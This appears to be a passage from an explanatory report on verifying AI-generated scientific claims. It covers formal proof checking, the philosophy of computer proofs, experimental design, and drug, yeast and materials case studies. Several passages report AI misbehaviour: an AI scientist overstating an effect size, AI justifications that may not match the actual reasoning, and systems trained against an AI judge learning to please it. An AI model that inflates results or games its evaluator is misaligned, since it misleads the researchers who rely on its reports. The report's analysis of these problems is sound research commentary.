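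One day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof, after running proof checkers on an export without runnable code. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. This guarantee is valuable, but it depends on assumptions. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so a proof that a checker is sound has to assume something stronger than the logic it checks, as well as that the computer runs the program correctly.

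Understanding AI writes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs. This leaves out the possibility that the formal statement does not match the intended theorem, though in this case the statement was the easiest part to check. A fault in the export could also affect several checkers at once. On 22 November, two more checks of the proof with Lean's official kernel were still running, although that kernel had already accepted every file separately. It would be very surprising if either failed.

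The proof also covers a generalized version of the hypothesis for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, but not for all the functions mathematicians would like to include. The Clay Institute still lists the problem as unsolved, because its prize rules require more than a formal check. Mathematicians are also working through a separate draft proof of about 900 pages, which Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If the draft holds up, it will give them a second reason to believe the hypothesis, and it may be easier to read than the first proof.

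Alpöge admits that he doesn't yet understand all of the arguments. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" and added that no human understands it yet. Rubinstein has published a draft explanation of the proof's methods.

### Can people know a theorem if they cannot follow its proof?

Philosophers argued about this after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976. The theorem is that four colours are enough for any flat map if neighbouring regions must have different colours. Appel and Haken reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, and a computer spent more than a thousand hours checking them.

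In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what mathematicians meant by "proof". A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through it from beginning to end. Nobody had done this for the computer's part, so belief in the theorem rested partly on evidence that the computer had worked properly, much as belief in a physical theory rests on experiments. Tymoczko imagined a Martian genius called Simon, who proves many theorems in the usual way and then begins to announce results whose proofs, he says, are too long to write down. His colleagues come to accept "Simon says" as a proof, and Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer had the same form.

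Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need to survey a proof to find out whether it is correct, but that this isn't part of what makes it a proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that mathematicians had long relied on lengthy calculations and trusted whoever did them, so if such reliance makes the four-colour theorem a matter of experience, many older theorems are too. Tyler Burge argued in 1998 that people can be entitled to rely on a computer, as they rely on memory, without first collecting evidence that it is reliable.

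Tymoczko was right that people who accept the Riemann hypothesis because of Alpöge's code are relying on processors, compilers and the reports of those who ran the checks. But his critics were right that this weakness is not special to computer proofs, since a referee who reads 900 pages also gets tired and can make mistakes.

The story of Simon fits Claude better than it fits Lean. If mathematicians had only Claude's statement that the Riemann hypothesis was true, they would have to rely on its record. Instead they have a file that anyone can download and test, and dozens of people have recompiled it. The original four-colour proof fell between these two cases, because it relied on programs written for that one problem. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal version in Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean, so mathematicians no longer had to trust those programs.

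Most of the complaints in 2026 were about understanding the proofs rather than whether the theorems are true. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians say they believe OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof but have learned very little from it. James Maynard of Oxford found it very difficult to extract any understanding from the paper, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought it could help the field after "some serious re-writing". The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, a statement of principles by mathematicians, values proofs for both the certainty they provide and the understanding they impart, but a machine-checked proof that nobody can read provides only certainty.

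This loss is serious because mathematicians often care more about new methods than about the answer. They have long assumed that the Riemann hypothesis is true. Terence Tao said in March 2026 that they prize such problems partly because solving them would probably require a new kind of mathematics. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct without showing whether it contains new mathematics.

Understanding a proof also helps people check other claims made about it. IT之家 reports that several groups of experts doubted whether OpenAI had understood its own Navier–Stokes proof, because the proof did not seem to follow an earlier method by two Spanish mathematicians, although the company had apparently assumed it did. Lean doesn't check a company's account of how its proof works, so readers should treat that account as a separate claim.

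In the past, mathematicians more often understood a proof by the time it had been formalized. According to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, Fields medalist Peter Scholze asked specialists in formal proof in 2020 to check an argument of his that hardly anyone else could judge, and they confirmed it half a year later. People wrote that formal proof, and they had to work out each step before they could write it down. When a model writes 17 million lines, mathematicians have to work out the steps afterwards.

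## Confirming a claim with new experiments

Software such as Lean can check that a proof is valid, but confirming that a drug kills leukaemia cells requires growing the cells, adding the drug and counting how many survive. The best evidence comes from a prospective confirmation, a new experiment that starts after the claim is final and whose outcome nobody knew beforehand, so its result can't have leaked or influenced the claim.

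Experiments to confirm a claim are expensive. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where a program can check a candidate solution at negligible cost, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative. Developers who can afford only a few experiments should design them so that a false claim would probably fail.

### The design, in order

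1. Write down the prediction, with a number, and the result that would refute it.
2. Choose comparison candidates, which are compounds or hypotheses of the same kind from a source other than the AI.
3. Add a positive control (a treatment known to work) and a negative control (one known to do nothing).
4. Hide from the experimenter which candidates the AI chose.
5. Measure, and analyse the measurements by a method chosen in advance.
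6. Ask another laboratory to repeat the experiment.

"This drug helps the cells" is too vague to test because almost any result would fit it. A usable prediction would be that the drug, at a stated dose, raises a particular measurement by at least 30% in cells from three donors, and that an average rise below 10% refutes the claim. A rise between the two leaves the question open. Developers who don't know the field can let the AI scientist propose the numbers, but a specialist should check them, because the system may propose a threshold so low that many other drugs would pass it.

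The controls show whether the experiment worked. If the positive control has no effect, the cells may have been unhealthy, so it means little if the AI's candidate also fails. If the negative control has an effect, something other than the drug is acting on the cells. Comparison candidates show how often the team would have succeeded without the AI, and they can come from a specialist's list, an older computer program or a random draw.

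A colleague who takes no further part hides the AI's choices by putting every candidate into identical tubes, labelling them with random codes and keeping the key until the analysis is final. Developers without a laboratory can send the coded tubes to a contract research company. The colleague should also randomise where each candidate goes on the plate. Liquid evaporates faster from the 36 edge wells of a standard 96-well plate, so if all the comparison drugs were there, evaporation alone could make the AI's drugs look different.

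It is easy to miscount observations. An instrument may measure 4,000 cells in one well, but those cells all received their treatment in the same pipetting step, so the well is a single observation. If an analyst counts each cell as a separate observation, nearly any pipetting error will look like a highly significant effect.

The last step is independent replication, in which people with no stake in the claim repeat the work using their own materials or data. A laboratory that repeats its own experiment will probably use the same batch of cells and the same thermometer, so a fault in either could affect both results.

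### What a positive result establishes

An experiment can show that an effect occurs without showing that the proposed mechanism causes it, that the effect holds under other conditions or that it is useful. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes how a group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden encountered several of these limits in work on brewer's yeast.

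The group gathered about 60,000 recorded relationships about yeast, and a program searched them for logical rules. The researchers combined these rules with measurements of the cells' chemistry to produce 1,933 hypotheses involving 16 amino acids. A language model designed experiments and translated them into instructions for laboratory robots. People chose hypotheses about five of the amino acids to test, and still had to carry plates between machines and refill supplies. The table gives the results from The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn*.

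| Supplement and stress | Result |
|---|---|
| Arginine with caffeine | Growth fell by more than the two separate effects would explain |
| Glutamate with spermine | Cells became more sensitive to spermine, but glutamate did not build up inside them as predicted |
| Arginine with lithium | Arginine did not rescue the cells, contrary to the prediction |
| Glutamate with formic acid | The result did not support the predicted mechanism |
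| Aminoadipate with formic acid | Growth improved by about 7% for each extra millimolar of aminoadipate |

With spermine, the researchers found an interaction but not the predicted build-up of glutamate, so another substance that the cells make from glutamate may be responsible. Testing a mechanism requires interfering with it. If the cells convert glutamate into a harmful substance, deleting the gene for that conversion should remove the sensitivity. If the sensitivity remains, the explanation is wrong, even if glutamate reliably produces the effect.

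When glutamate did not protect the yeast as predicted, the researchers fed the new chemical measurements back into the system. A statistical model ranked the substances that might explain resistance to formic acid, and aminoadipate emerged as a candidate. The growth experiment that followed could confirm this idea, but the measurements could not, because the idea came from them. The group would have tested the ranking better by also trying a few substances from further down the list. Without those comparisons, nobody can tell whether aminoadipate is special or whether many such supplements help a little.

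Other laboratories would have to try other strains and growth conditions to find out how far the effect extends. Formic acid forms when manufacturers break down plant material to make biofuel, and it slows the yeast, so an additive that protects the yeast might be valuable. But the extra fuel would have to be worth more than the aminoadipate cost.

### Three leukaemia drugs out of five

The researchers also asked Google's co-scientist, the system that proposed the borrowed phage tails, for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. The drugs had to stop leukaemia cells from multiplying at concentrations a laboratory could test. According to the version of the work that *Nature* published in May 2026, experts selected from 30 candidates, and three of the five drugs tested in the laboratory gave positive results.

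The 95% interval for three successes out of five runs from 23% to 88%. Even if the true rate is 60%, this is hard to interpret without knowing how other methods would have done, and the paper contains no comparison with established computational methods for finding new uses for drugs. Let *q* be the share of plausible candidates that would pass the same test whoever picked them. The probability of at least three hits in five is then

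10*q*³(1 − *q*)² + 5*q*⁴(1 − *q*) + *q*⁵

| Share of plausible candidates that would succeed anyway | Chance of 3 or more hits in 5 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 6% |
| 30% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% |

If *q* is 10%, the co-scientist and the experts almost certainly chose better than chance, but if it is 30%, a less capable system would do as well about one time in six. *q* may be high, because the system's proposals included binimetinib and pacritinib, which already had preclinical evidence in this cancer, and because many compounds kill cancer cells in a dish at a high enough dose. Three hits are therefore weak evidence that the co-scientist does better than a haematologist with a search engine.

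A comparison group of five drugs would have helped only a little. Even if all five had failed, a split that lopsided would occur by chance 8% of the time if the two groups were equally good. With one success among the five, the chance rises to 26%. The researchers would need about 42 drugs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true hit rates of 60% and 30%. Testing that many is feasible with cells on plates, but not in patients.

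A more unusual suggestion from the co-scientist was KIRA6, a compound that nobody had tested in this cancer. *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug* (Clinical Laboratory International, 2026) reports that the co-scientist named KIRA6 without further human input, and that the compound killed leukaemia cells at concentrations up to 18 times lower than those that harmed healthy cells. The healthy cells were an important control, because a general poison would have killed both kinds at about the same dose. However, 18 is the most favourable ratio, and other leukaemia cells may have been less sensitive.

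KIRA6 blocks two proteins that could explain why it kills leukaemia cells. The obvious candidate is IRE1α, an enzyme that helps cells cope with badly folded proteins. The other is KIT, which drives growth in some leukaemias. Mahameed and colleagues reported in 2019 that KIRA6 strongly blocks KIT too. To test whether IRE1α is the explanation, an experimenter could remove its gene and add KIRA6 to the cells that survive. If KIRA6 killed them at the same dose as before, it would have to be working in some other way.

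The American Association for Cancer Research's *Eye on AI* (2026) describes the task as finding new uses for approved drugs. These drugs are appealing because doctors already know their side effects and safe doses in people. KIRA6 is a research compound without that record, so it would need much more testing before use in patients than an approved drug with the same results in cells.

### Robin's candidate for an eye disease

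Robin, the AI scientist from FutureHouse, looked for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. The retinal pigment epithelium is a layer of cells behind the light-sensing cells of the eye. It swallows and digests the worn-out tips of the light-sensing cells, a process called phagocytosis, which works less well with age and in people with the disease. Robin proposed looking for drugs that increase phagocytosis.

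In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe two rounds of experiments. Robin proposed and ranked 30 existing drugs, and people tested the top five. One of them, Y-27632, increased phagocytosis. Y-27632 blocks ROCK, an enzyme that helps control a cell's internal skeleton. Robin then suggested more drugs, and people tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan prescribe for glaucoma.

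The researchers used ARPE-19, a line of retinal cells that laboratories have grown for decades from a single donor. They gave the cells a drug, waited an hour, added beads that glow once a cell has swallowed them, and measured the glow three hours later. Robin had suggested using pieces of light-sensing cells, but the researchers used beads because they were available. This matters because the beads were based on *E. coli* bacteria, and retinal cells may swallow bacteria by a different route from the one they use for pieces of light-sensing cells, which they normally swallow.

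In Robin's analysis, ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold over the solvent alone. A human analyst calculated a 1.75-fold increase from the same experiment, and Clinical Laboratory International reports a 1.89-fold increase from the *Nature* paper of May 2026. Robin and the human analyst both found an increase, so the direction of the effect looks sound, but Robin's figure is more than four times the analyst's. The analyst subtracted the background glow of cells without beads, but this can't explain the gap because Ghareeb and colleagues found that glow to be minimal. If they had chosen one method of analysis beforehand, readers would know which figure to use.

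The claim that ripasudil is better than Y-27632 has another weakness. The researchers tested each drug at the highest concentration they found in the literature, which was 100 micromolar for ripasudil and 20 micromolar for Y-27632. Ripasudil may have performed better because its concentration was five times as high. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that a definitive comparison would need other doses and longer exposure.

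It is also unclear how many drugs the researchers tried. The preprint's text accounts for 15 treatments, but its list contains 21 compounds, which makes 20 treatments if the two used in combination count as one. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025), the company's own announcement, mentions ten drugs in the first round instead of five, which would explain the difference. The more drugs they tried, the more the winning drug's result may be due to luck.

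Parts of the idea had already been published. Robin's literature search had found a paper showing that Y-27632 improves phagocytosis in sluggish human retinal cells, and researchers had suggested ROCK inhibitors for the wet form of the disease. *Ripasudil alleviated the inflammation of RPE cells by targeting the miR-136-5p/ROCK/NLRP3 pathway* had examined ripasudil itself in retinal cells, though against inflammation. FutureHouse maintains that, to its knowledge, nobody had proposed ROCK inhibitors for the dry form. Tran reports in *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that the neuroscientist Konrad Kording thinks anyone in the field would have recognised the hypothesis as meaningful. The earlier work makes Robin's claim less novel but more likely to be true.

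Ripasudil could be compared with drugs found in earlier screens. In *A Human Retinal Pigment Epithelium-Based Screening Platform*, Schreiter, Vafia and colleagues (2020) searched for drugs that increase phagocytosis, using pieces of light-sensing cells instead of beads. *Epithelial phenotype restoring drugs suppress macular degeneration phenotypes in an iPSC model* reports two more drugs, found by testing many compounds on retinal cells grown from stem cells, although the goal there was to reduce harmful deposits. If ripasudil did better than the hits from such screens in the same blinded experiment, that would be much stronger evidence for Robin than doing better than the solvent.

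| Question | Evidence so far | What would help next |
|---|---|---|
| Does ripasudil increase phagocytosis? | Yes in ARPE-19 cells, by a factor of about 1.8 | A blinded test at several doses |
| Why? | Y-27632 tripled the activity of *ABCA1*, a gene for a pump that removes fats from cells | Switching off *ABCA1* to see whether the benefit disappears |
| Does the effect hold elsewhere? | FutureHouse reported in 2026 that it had validated findings in human retinal stem cells | Another laboratory, patients' cells, and pieces of light-sensing cells |
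| Does it help patients? | Unknown | Animal studies, then clinical trials |

The *ABCA1* result comes from the earlier drug, and Ghareeb and colleagues note that anything that increases phagocytosis might have the same effect on the gene. A cell that has just swallowed a lot of material may need to pump out more fat. In that case, the change in *ABCA1* would be a consequence of the phagocytosis rather than part of its cause.

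### New reactions from a robotic laboratory

Google DeepMind and the Polish company Molecule.one tested a different kind of claim, about a new way to make compounds. Inc. Russia reports that they combined the model Gemini 4 Argon with Maria, the platform that runs Molecule.one's robotic laboratory, and let the AI choose a promising direction. The AI proposed forming bonds between carbon atoms by removing a nitrogen atom from a molecule, with all the steps in one vessel. The project took 31 days.

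The AI planned 384 experiments in half an hour, and most of the reactions failed. Chemists found that some starting materials were incompatible with the process and helped the AI correct the conditions. Together, the chemists and the AI ended up with 52 compounds. These show that the corrected method works for some materials, but they can't be credited to the AI alone. To measure what the AI contributes, a developer should score the first plan before any chemist comments on it, and test each correction separately as a new claim.

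Of the 52 compounds, 39 had no exact match in two large commercial catalogues. This is weak evidence that they are new, because catalogues list only what companies sell, and a chemist may already have described the same compound in a journal or patent. New compounds are also fairly easy to make, since a working reaction applied to an unusual pair of ingredients will often produce one. If the method is reliable, it would be more valuable than any of the 39 compounds. Its reagent costs less than a tenth as much as the specialised alternative, but nobody has yet tested the method on an industrial scale.

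Molecule.one had done a similar project with OpenAI, with a more informative follow-up. Chan–Lam coupling forms carbon–nitrogen bonds, which many medicines contain, but OpenAI says it works better for some classes of molecule than others. GPT-5.4 suggested that mild oxidants similar to a compound called TEMPO would improve the reaction for a difficult class, the primary sulfonamides. After robots had run a large set of reactions, chemists repeated representative ones by hand on a larger scale. According to R&D World, they got higher yields for 11 of 14 pairs of ingredients, and more than twice the yield for eight.

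Each pair of ingredients serves as its own comparison, which removes most of the doubt about whether the AI picked easy cases. If the change made no difference and each yield was equally likely to rise or fall, 11 or more of the 14 yields would rise 2.9% of the time. The size of the improvements makes chance an even less likely explanation. Repeating the reactions by hand also guarded against faults specific to the robots, such as poor mixing in tiny wells. The test would have been even stronger if chemists with no connection to the project had chosen the 14 pairs.

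### A-Lab: when the measurement repeats the prediction

Robots can also wrongly confirm a claim, as a dispute over new materials showed in 2023 and 2024. In November 2023, Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues reported in *Nature* on A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California. Software proposed the recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and other software used X-ray measurements to identify what had formed. The researchers said that in 17 days A-Lab had tried to make 58 compounds that calculations predicted to be stable, and had made 41 of them, all new.

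A crystal scatters X-rays at angles that depend on the spacing of its atoms, so each compound gives a characteristic pattern of peaks. To interpret a pattern, an analyst usually starts from a possible structure, calculates the peaks it would produce, and adjusts the structure until the calculated and measured patterns agree. This process, called Rietveld refinement, takes judgement because a wrong structure can often be adjusted until it fits fairly well, but A-Lab left it to a program.

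Robert Palgrave of University College London objected soon after publication. He, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and other colleagues examined A-Lab's products one by one in a January 2024 preprint, which *PRX Energy* published in March. They concluded that A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. Some of the fits were poor, and about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds whose atoms are arranged less regularly than predicted.

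Suppose the calculation predicts a crystal in which two metals occupy separate, fixed positions. In the furnace, the metals may instead scatter at random over those positions, forming a disordered version that chemists had often made before. The two versions give very similar X-ray patterns, except that the ordered one usually has a few extra peaks, which can be faint. A program that starts from the ordered structure may report a good fit to either pattern. Unless somebody looks for the extra peaks, the likelihood ratio of a good fit is close to 1.

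Ceder replied that a person could do a better refinement than A-Lab's software, and that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. That is a fair defence of the robots, which mixed, heated and measured powders for 17 days with little help, but it doesn't support the claim of 41 new materials, which depended on identifying the powders correctly. Palgrave, Schoop and their colleagues ended by asking the field for reliable automated refinement and for predictions that allow for disorder.

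A-Lab's measurements were real, but the program that interpreted them looked for the structures another program had predicted. The developers of such a laboratory could send coded samples, including some known disordered compounds as negative controls, to a crystallographer who does not know the predicted structures. If the crystallographer or the program identified the controls as new ordered materials, the developers would discover the problem before announcing anything.

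### Choosing what to test

An AI scientist can propose far more claims than a laboratory can test, so someone has to choose which ones to test. The easiest way to test a claim is to compare it with old results. The Chalmers system stores every result, including the failures. When it proposed that proline protects yeast against formic acid, its database already held the relevant measurements, because proline had been a control in an earlier experiment. The measurements contradicted the hypothesis, so the laboratory could spend its time on other work.

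Developers can rank the remaining claims by multiplying the probability that each is true by what it would be worth, then dividing by the cost of testing it. Suppose one claim has a 30% chance of being true, would be worth $100,000 and costs $10,000 to test. Its expected value is three times the cost. Another has only a 5% chance of being true, but would be worth $2 million and costs $20,000 to test. Its expected value is five times the cost, so it should be tested first even though it is less likely to be true. These inputs are guesses, and developers who take the probabilities from the AI's own confidence should first check that the claims it is more confident in turn out to be true more often.

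When several claims are rival explanations of one fact, the best experiment is one that would rule out about half of them. With eight explanations, of which exactly one is true, three such experiments can be enough, whereas testing them one by one could take seven. *Boolean matrix logic programming for active learning of gene functions* (2024) reports that the first Robot Scientist, an automated yeast laboratory of the early 2000s, worked in a similar way, choosing experiments to minimise the expected cost of finding out what certain genes do, and learned much more efficiently than with randomly chosen experiments. A successor called Eve chose compounds for drug tests. *Genesis* (2024) reports that Eve's choices outperformed standard screening, but this result came from an economic model, not a direct comparison of hits.

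Many teams test only the highest-ranked candidates. Robin ranks its drugs with a language model that has instructions based on experts' preferences. On average, 7.25 of the model's top ten drugs were also in the experts' top ten, more than twice as many as random selection would give. When shown the same pair of drugs again, the model made the same choice 88% of the time, while the experts did so 61% of the time. But neither result shows that highly ranked drugs work more often in the laboratory. A team would have to test some low-ranked drugs too to find that out.

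Testing only the favourites also gives a misleading hit rate. Suppose a system makes 1,000 claims, and a team tests the 40 it likes best and finds that 20 are true. That 50% hit rate may not hold for the other 960. If the team also tests 20 of those at random and finds one true, the best estimate for the 960 is 5%, or 48 true claims. The system's overall rate would then be about 7% (68 out of 1,000). With only 20 random tests, the true rate among the 960 could be anywhere from about 1% to 24%, but even 24% is less than half the favourites' rate.

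A reasonable compromise is to reserve perhaps a fifth or a third of the tests for claims drawn at random from those that nobody favoured. The team should make the draw before any results come in, and publish every result. Most of these tests will fail, which makes them hard to justify to funders. But they give an estimate of how often the untested claims would pass, and they show how much the selection contributed. In the leukaemia study, experts chose five of the co-scientist's 30 candidate drugs for laboratory testing. If the researchers had also tested five of the other 25 and again found three hits, the experts' selection would have added little, and the high hit rate would be due to the quality of the whole list or to an easy test.

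## Deciding how much evidence a claim needs

No check makes a claim certain, so somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough to call the claim a discovery. Scientists and philosophers disagree about whether an AI's claims should need more evidence than a person's, whether a good track record can replace checking each claim, and whether anybody has to understand the result.

### The same standard for people and machines

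The simplest position is that a claim needs the same evidence regardless of who or what made it. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) points out that many discoveries had strange origins and became scientific through rigorous justification afterwards. The chemist August Kekulé supposedly thought of benzene's ring structure in a dream. Chemists accepted the ring because it matched the number of different compounds they could make from benzene.

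Jocelyn Bell Burnell was a second-year doctoral student in 1967 when she noticed a repeating signal in the output of a radio telescope. She could not explain it, but it came from the first known pulsar, a star that emits regular pulses. Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, use her case to argue that a discoverer does not need expertise. They are writing about who gets credit, but the example also shows that a finding can be sound even when the person who made it cannot judge it, because other astronomers could check it by pointing a telescope at the same patch of sky.

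Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, argues that researchers don't need to know how a neural network arrived at a hypothesis if they then test it in the ordinary way. The network's opacity matters when they treat its output itself as knowledge. By this rule, researchers can test a drug without knowing why an AI scientist picked it, but they need to check the AI's claim that a dataset shows the drug works.

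The main objection is that reviewers cannot apply the usual standard to an AI's work. *The Age of AI Agents* gives three reasons: the system's stated justification may not be the reasoning that produced the result, there is too much output to review, and some failures leave no trace a reviewer could see. Peer review also depends on trust. If a paper says that three contaminated samples were excluded, a reviewer normally believes it, partly because scientists who lie about such things risk their careers. An AI scientist has no career to lose, so *The Age of AI Agents* recommends that developers make the system's whole workflow observable instead of relying on trust.

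Defenders of a single standard can accept this. The amount of evidence required stays the same, but developers have to publish more of the record before anyone can tell whether a claim has met the standard. A mismatch between the system's stated and actual reasoning also matters less once there is outside evidence. For example, a drug that kills leukaemia cells in a blinded experiment does so whatever the system's reasons for choosing it.

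### A stricter standard for machine claims

Others would demand more evidence for AI's claims because these are numerous, fluent and easy to produce. Kamitani and Shirakawa, who make the most detailed case, argue that people overestimate how surprising a convincing result is. People imagine the system could have produced a vast range of outputs, when it can produce only a narrow range, much of it convincing.

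In Kamitani and Shirakawa's illustration, an observer imagines a million possible outputs and assumes that a convincing one would appear by chance once in a million times, but the system actually produces one once in 50 times when there is nothing to find. If a true finding looks convincing 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 45, but the observer thinks it is 900,000. If the system makes 20 independent attempts and reports the best, a convincing output appears 33% of the time when there is nothing to find, and the ratio falls to 2.7. They call the gap between the imagined and the actual evidence "phantom evidence". More detail and better prose widen the gap because they make a chance result seem less likely without changing how likely it is.

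Their main example comes from neuroscience, where programs try to reconstruct what a person is looking at from brain activity. Modern image generators can produce a realistic picture even if the brain data contribute almost nothing. Suppose 95% of genuine reconstructions and 90% of spurious ones look realistic. Realism then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.06. A better test is whether the reconstruction can be used to pick out the true picture from 100 candidates. If this works for 90% of genuine reconstructions and 1% of spurious ones, passing the test has a likelihood ratio of 90.

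The number of claims is a separate problem. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) argues that no community of reviewers could evaluate ten times as many papers as today, and that handing the job to AI only raises the question of who evaluates the AI reviewers. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, adds that readers can no longer rely on polished prose to judge how researchers did the work. He proposes that people spend their reviewing time deciding which contributions deserve a field's attention.

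One objection to a stricter standard for claims made with AI is that it penalises true claims for their origin. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) warns that a norm against exploring ideas with AI could slow mathematics down, and favours keeping the emphasis on correctness, novelty, significance and clarity. If researchers faced a stricter standard whenever they admitted using AI, some would stop admitting it.

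The extra evidence required of a claim should depend on how it arose, not on whether a machine made it. Suppose scientists want every accepted claim to have a 95% chance of being true. A claim that starts with a 20% chance needs a combined likelihood ratio of 76 to get there, while one that starts at 2% needs 931, or about twelve times as much evidence. A person who tries 166 analyses and reports the best should face the same correction as an AI scientist that does so.

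Better models might also solve the problem, if their convincing outputs were nearly always true. Kamitani and Shirakawa reply that this depends on what developers reward in training. If developers train a system against an AI judge that sees only the output, the system learns to satisfy the judge, and the judge's approval gradually stops distinguishing true outputs from false ones.

### Trusting a process with a good record

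People rely on many results that nobody has followed step by step, including weather forecasts. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know everything about it that is relevant to justifying its result. Computer simulations are usually opaque because they carry out more steps than anyone could check. Durán and Formanek (2018) argue in *Grounds for trust* that researchers can still be justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable, meaning it tends to produce true results.

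They call this computational reliabilism and base it on the work of the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who illustrated the idea with an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, but a good cup that an unreliable machine produced by luck does not. Durán and Formanek list four grounds for considering a simulation reliable:

- Researchers have verified that the program solves its equations correctly, and validated its results against measurements.
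- Models built in different ways agree. For example, researchers compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one that followed individual people and one that modelled whole populations linked by travel.
- Similar simulations have a history of successes and failures that people can examine.
- Experts judge the simulation sound. This is weak evidence by itself, because experts have idiosyncrasies.

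In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the position to machine learning and warns against relying on accuracy alone. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had not merely memorised noise. Durán argues that Wu and Zhang still had no justification for believing that someone is a criminal because of their face.

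Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West of the University of Washington suggested a simpler explanation, that the non-criminals were smiling slightly. Wu and Zhang could not have discovered this by shuffling the labels, because the difference between the two sets of photographs was real. They would have needed photographs from a new source, or a colleague who asked how each group's pictures had been taken. This is why Durán counts scientific practice and the judgement of a research community, along with technical performance, as signs of reliability.

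Critics object that the methods used to establish reliability may themselves be unreliable. Durán and Formanek agree that researchers must justify each of these methods too, and admit that they cannot say where this series of justifications ends. The same problem applies to thermometers, but scientists trust them because several independent ways of measuring temperature agree.

Humphreys pointed out that a face-recognition system could nearly always find the right suspect but once identify an innocent person, a mistake serious enough to make people doubt that they should rely on it. One answer is to demand greater reliability where mistakes do more harm.

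An AI system's good track record is most useful for judging its routine claims. If a claim is surprising, the system's record on similar claims provides only a base rate, so the claim itself still needs checking.

### Requiring that somebody understand the result

*AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (Channing and Ghosh, 2025) defines scientific discovery as producing new explanatory understanding, so an accurate prediction is not enough. It cites a model that predicted the paths of planets very accurately without having learned Newton's law of gravity. When researchers extracted the forces implied by the model's predictions, they did not match the real forces. Scientists can apply Newton's law to an unfamiliar planetary system, but they do not know where such a model will start to fail.

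Understanding also lets other people continue the work. The physicist Eun-Ah Kim, who uses deliberately simple neural networks, told Zhang (2024), in *Scientists Turn to AI While Lawmakers Consider Guidelines*, that when a machine does all the thinking out of sight, "it does not allow us to build on it." *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* similarly holds that a result becomes part of mathematics when people know why the statement is natural, which ideas make the proof work and what new questions it opens up. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin's worry that if AI settles conjectures quickly, researchers may miss the failed attempts and tool-building through which they and their fields develop.

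Demanding an explanation would disqualify many accepted findings. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works. Duede and Friedman note that some discoveries, such as X-rays and the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, consist of revealing a gap in what scientists understand. Under that demand, these would not have counted as discoveries until years later.

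*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), an essay on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, argues that the Lean check settles whether the statement is true, while the mathematical community decides whether it counts as mathematics yet. This distinction seems right, and it also applies outside mathematics. People who announce a result should state how likely it is to be true and, separately, whether anyone can explain it. If nobody can explain it, that is a reason to research it further and to be cautious about using it under new conditions, but not to call it false.

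### What existing thresholds protect against

Particle physicists usually claim a discovery only at five standard deviations, or five sigma. Background noise alone would produce a signal at least that strong about once in 3.5 million times. The threshold protects mainly against chance results, which are more likely to turn up when people search many places at once. In December 2015, two detectors at CERN recorded more pairs of photons than expected at around 750 gigaelectronvolts. The larger excess was above three sigma by itself, but only about two once physicists allowed for all the energies they had searched. It disappeared in 2016 when they collected more data.

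A five-sigma threshold would help with AI scientists that run enormous numbers of tests. A million independent tests on pure noise would produce about 50,000 results with a p-value below 0.05, but on average only 0.3 results that reach five sigma.

A five-sigma threshold does not protect against faulty equipment. In 2011 the OPERA experiment reported, at six sigma, that neutrinos had travelled faster than light, and the main cause was a badly connected fibre-optic cable. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that an unnoticed fault will mimic the signal, the false-pass rate cannot be lower than one in a thousand, however many sigma the result has.

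The physicist Louis Lyons proposed in 2013 that the threshold for claiming a discovery should depend on how surprising the claim is and how easily errors could have produced the result. He suggested three sigma for the production of single top quarks, which theory predicted, and more than eight for neutrinos travelling faster than light.

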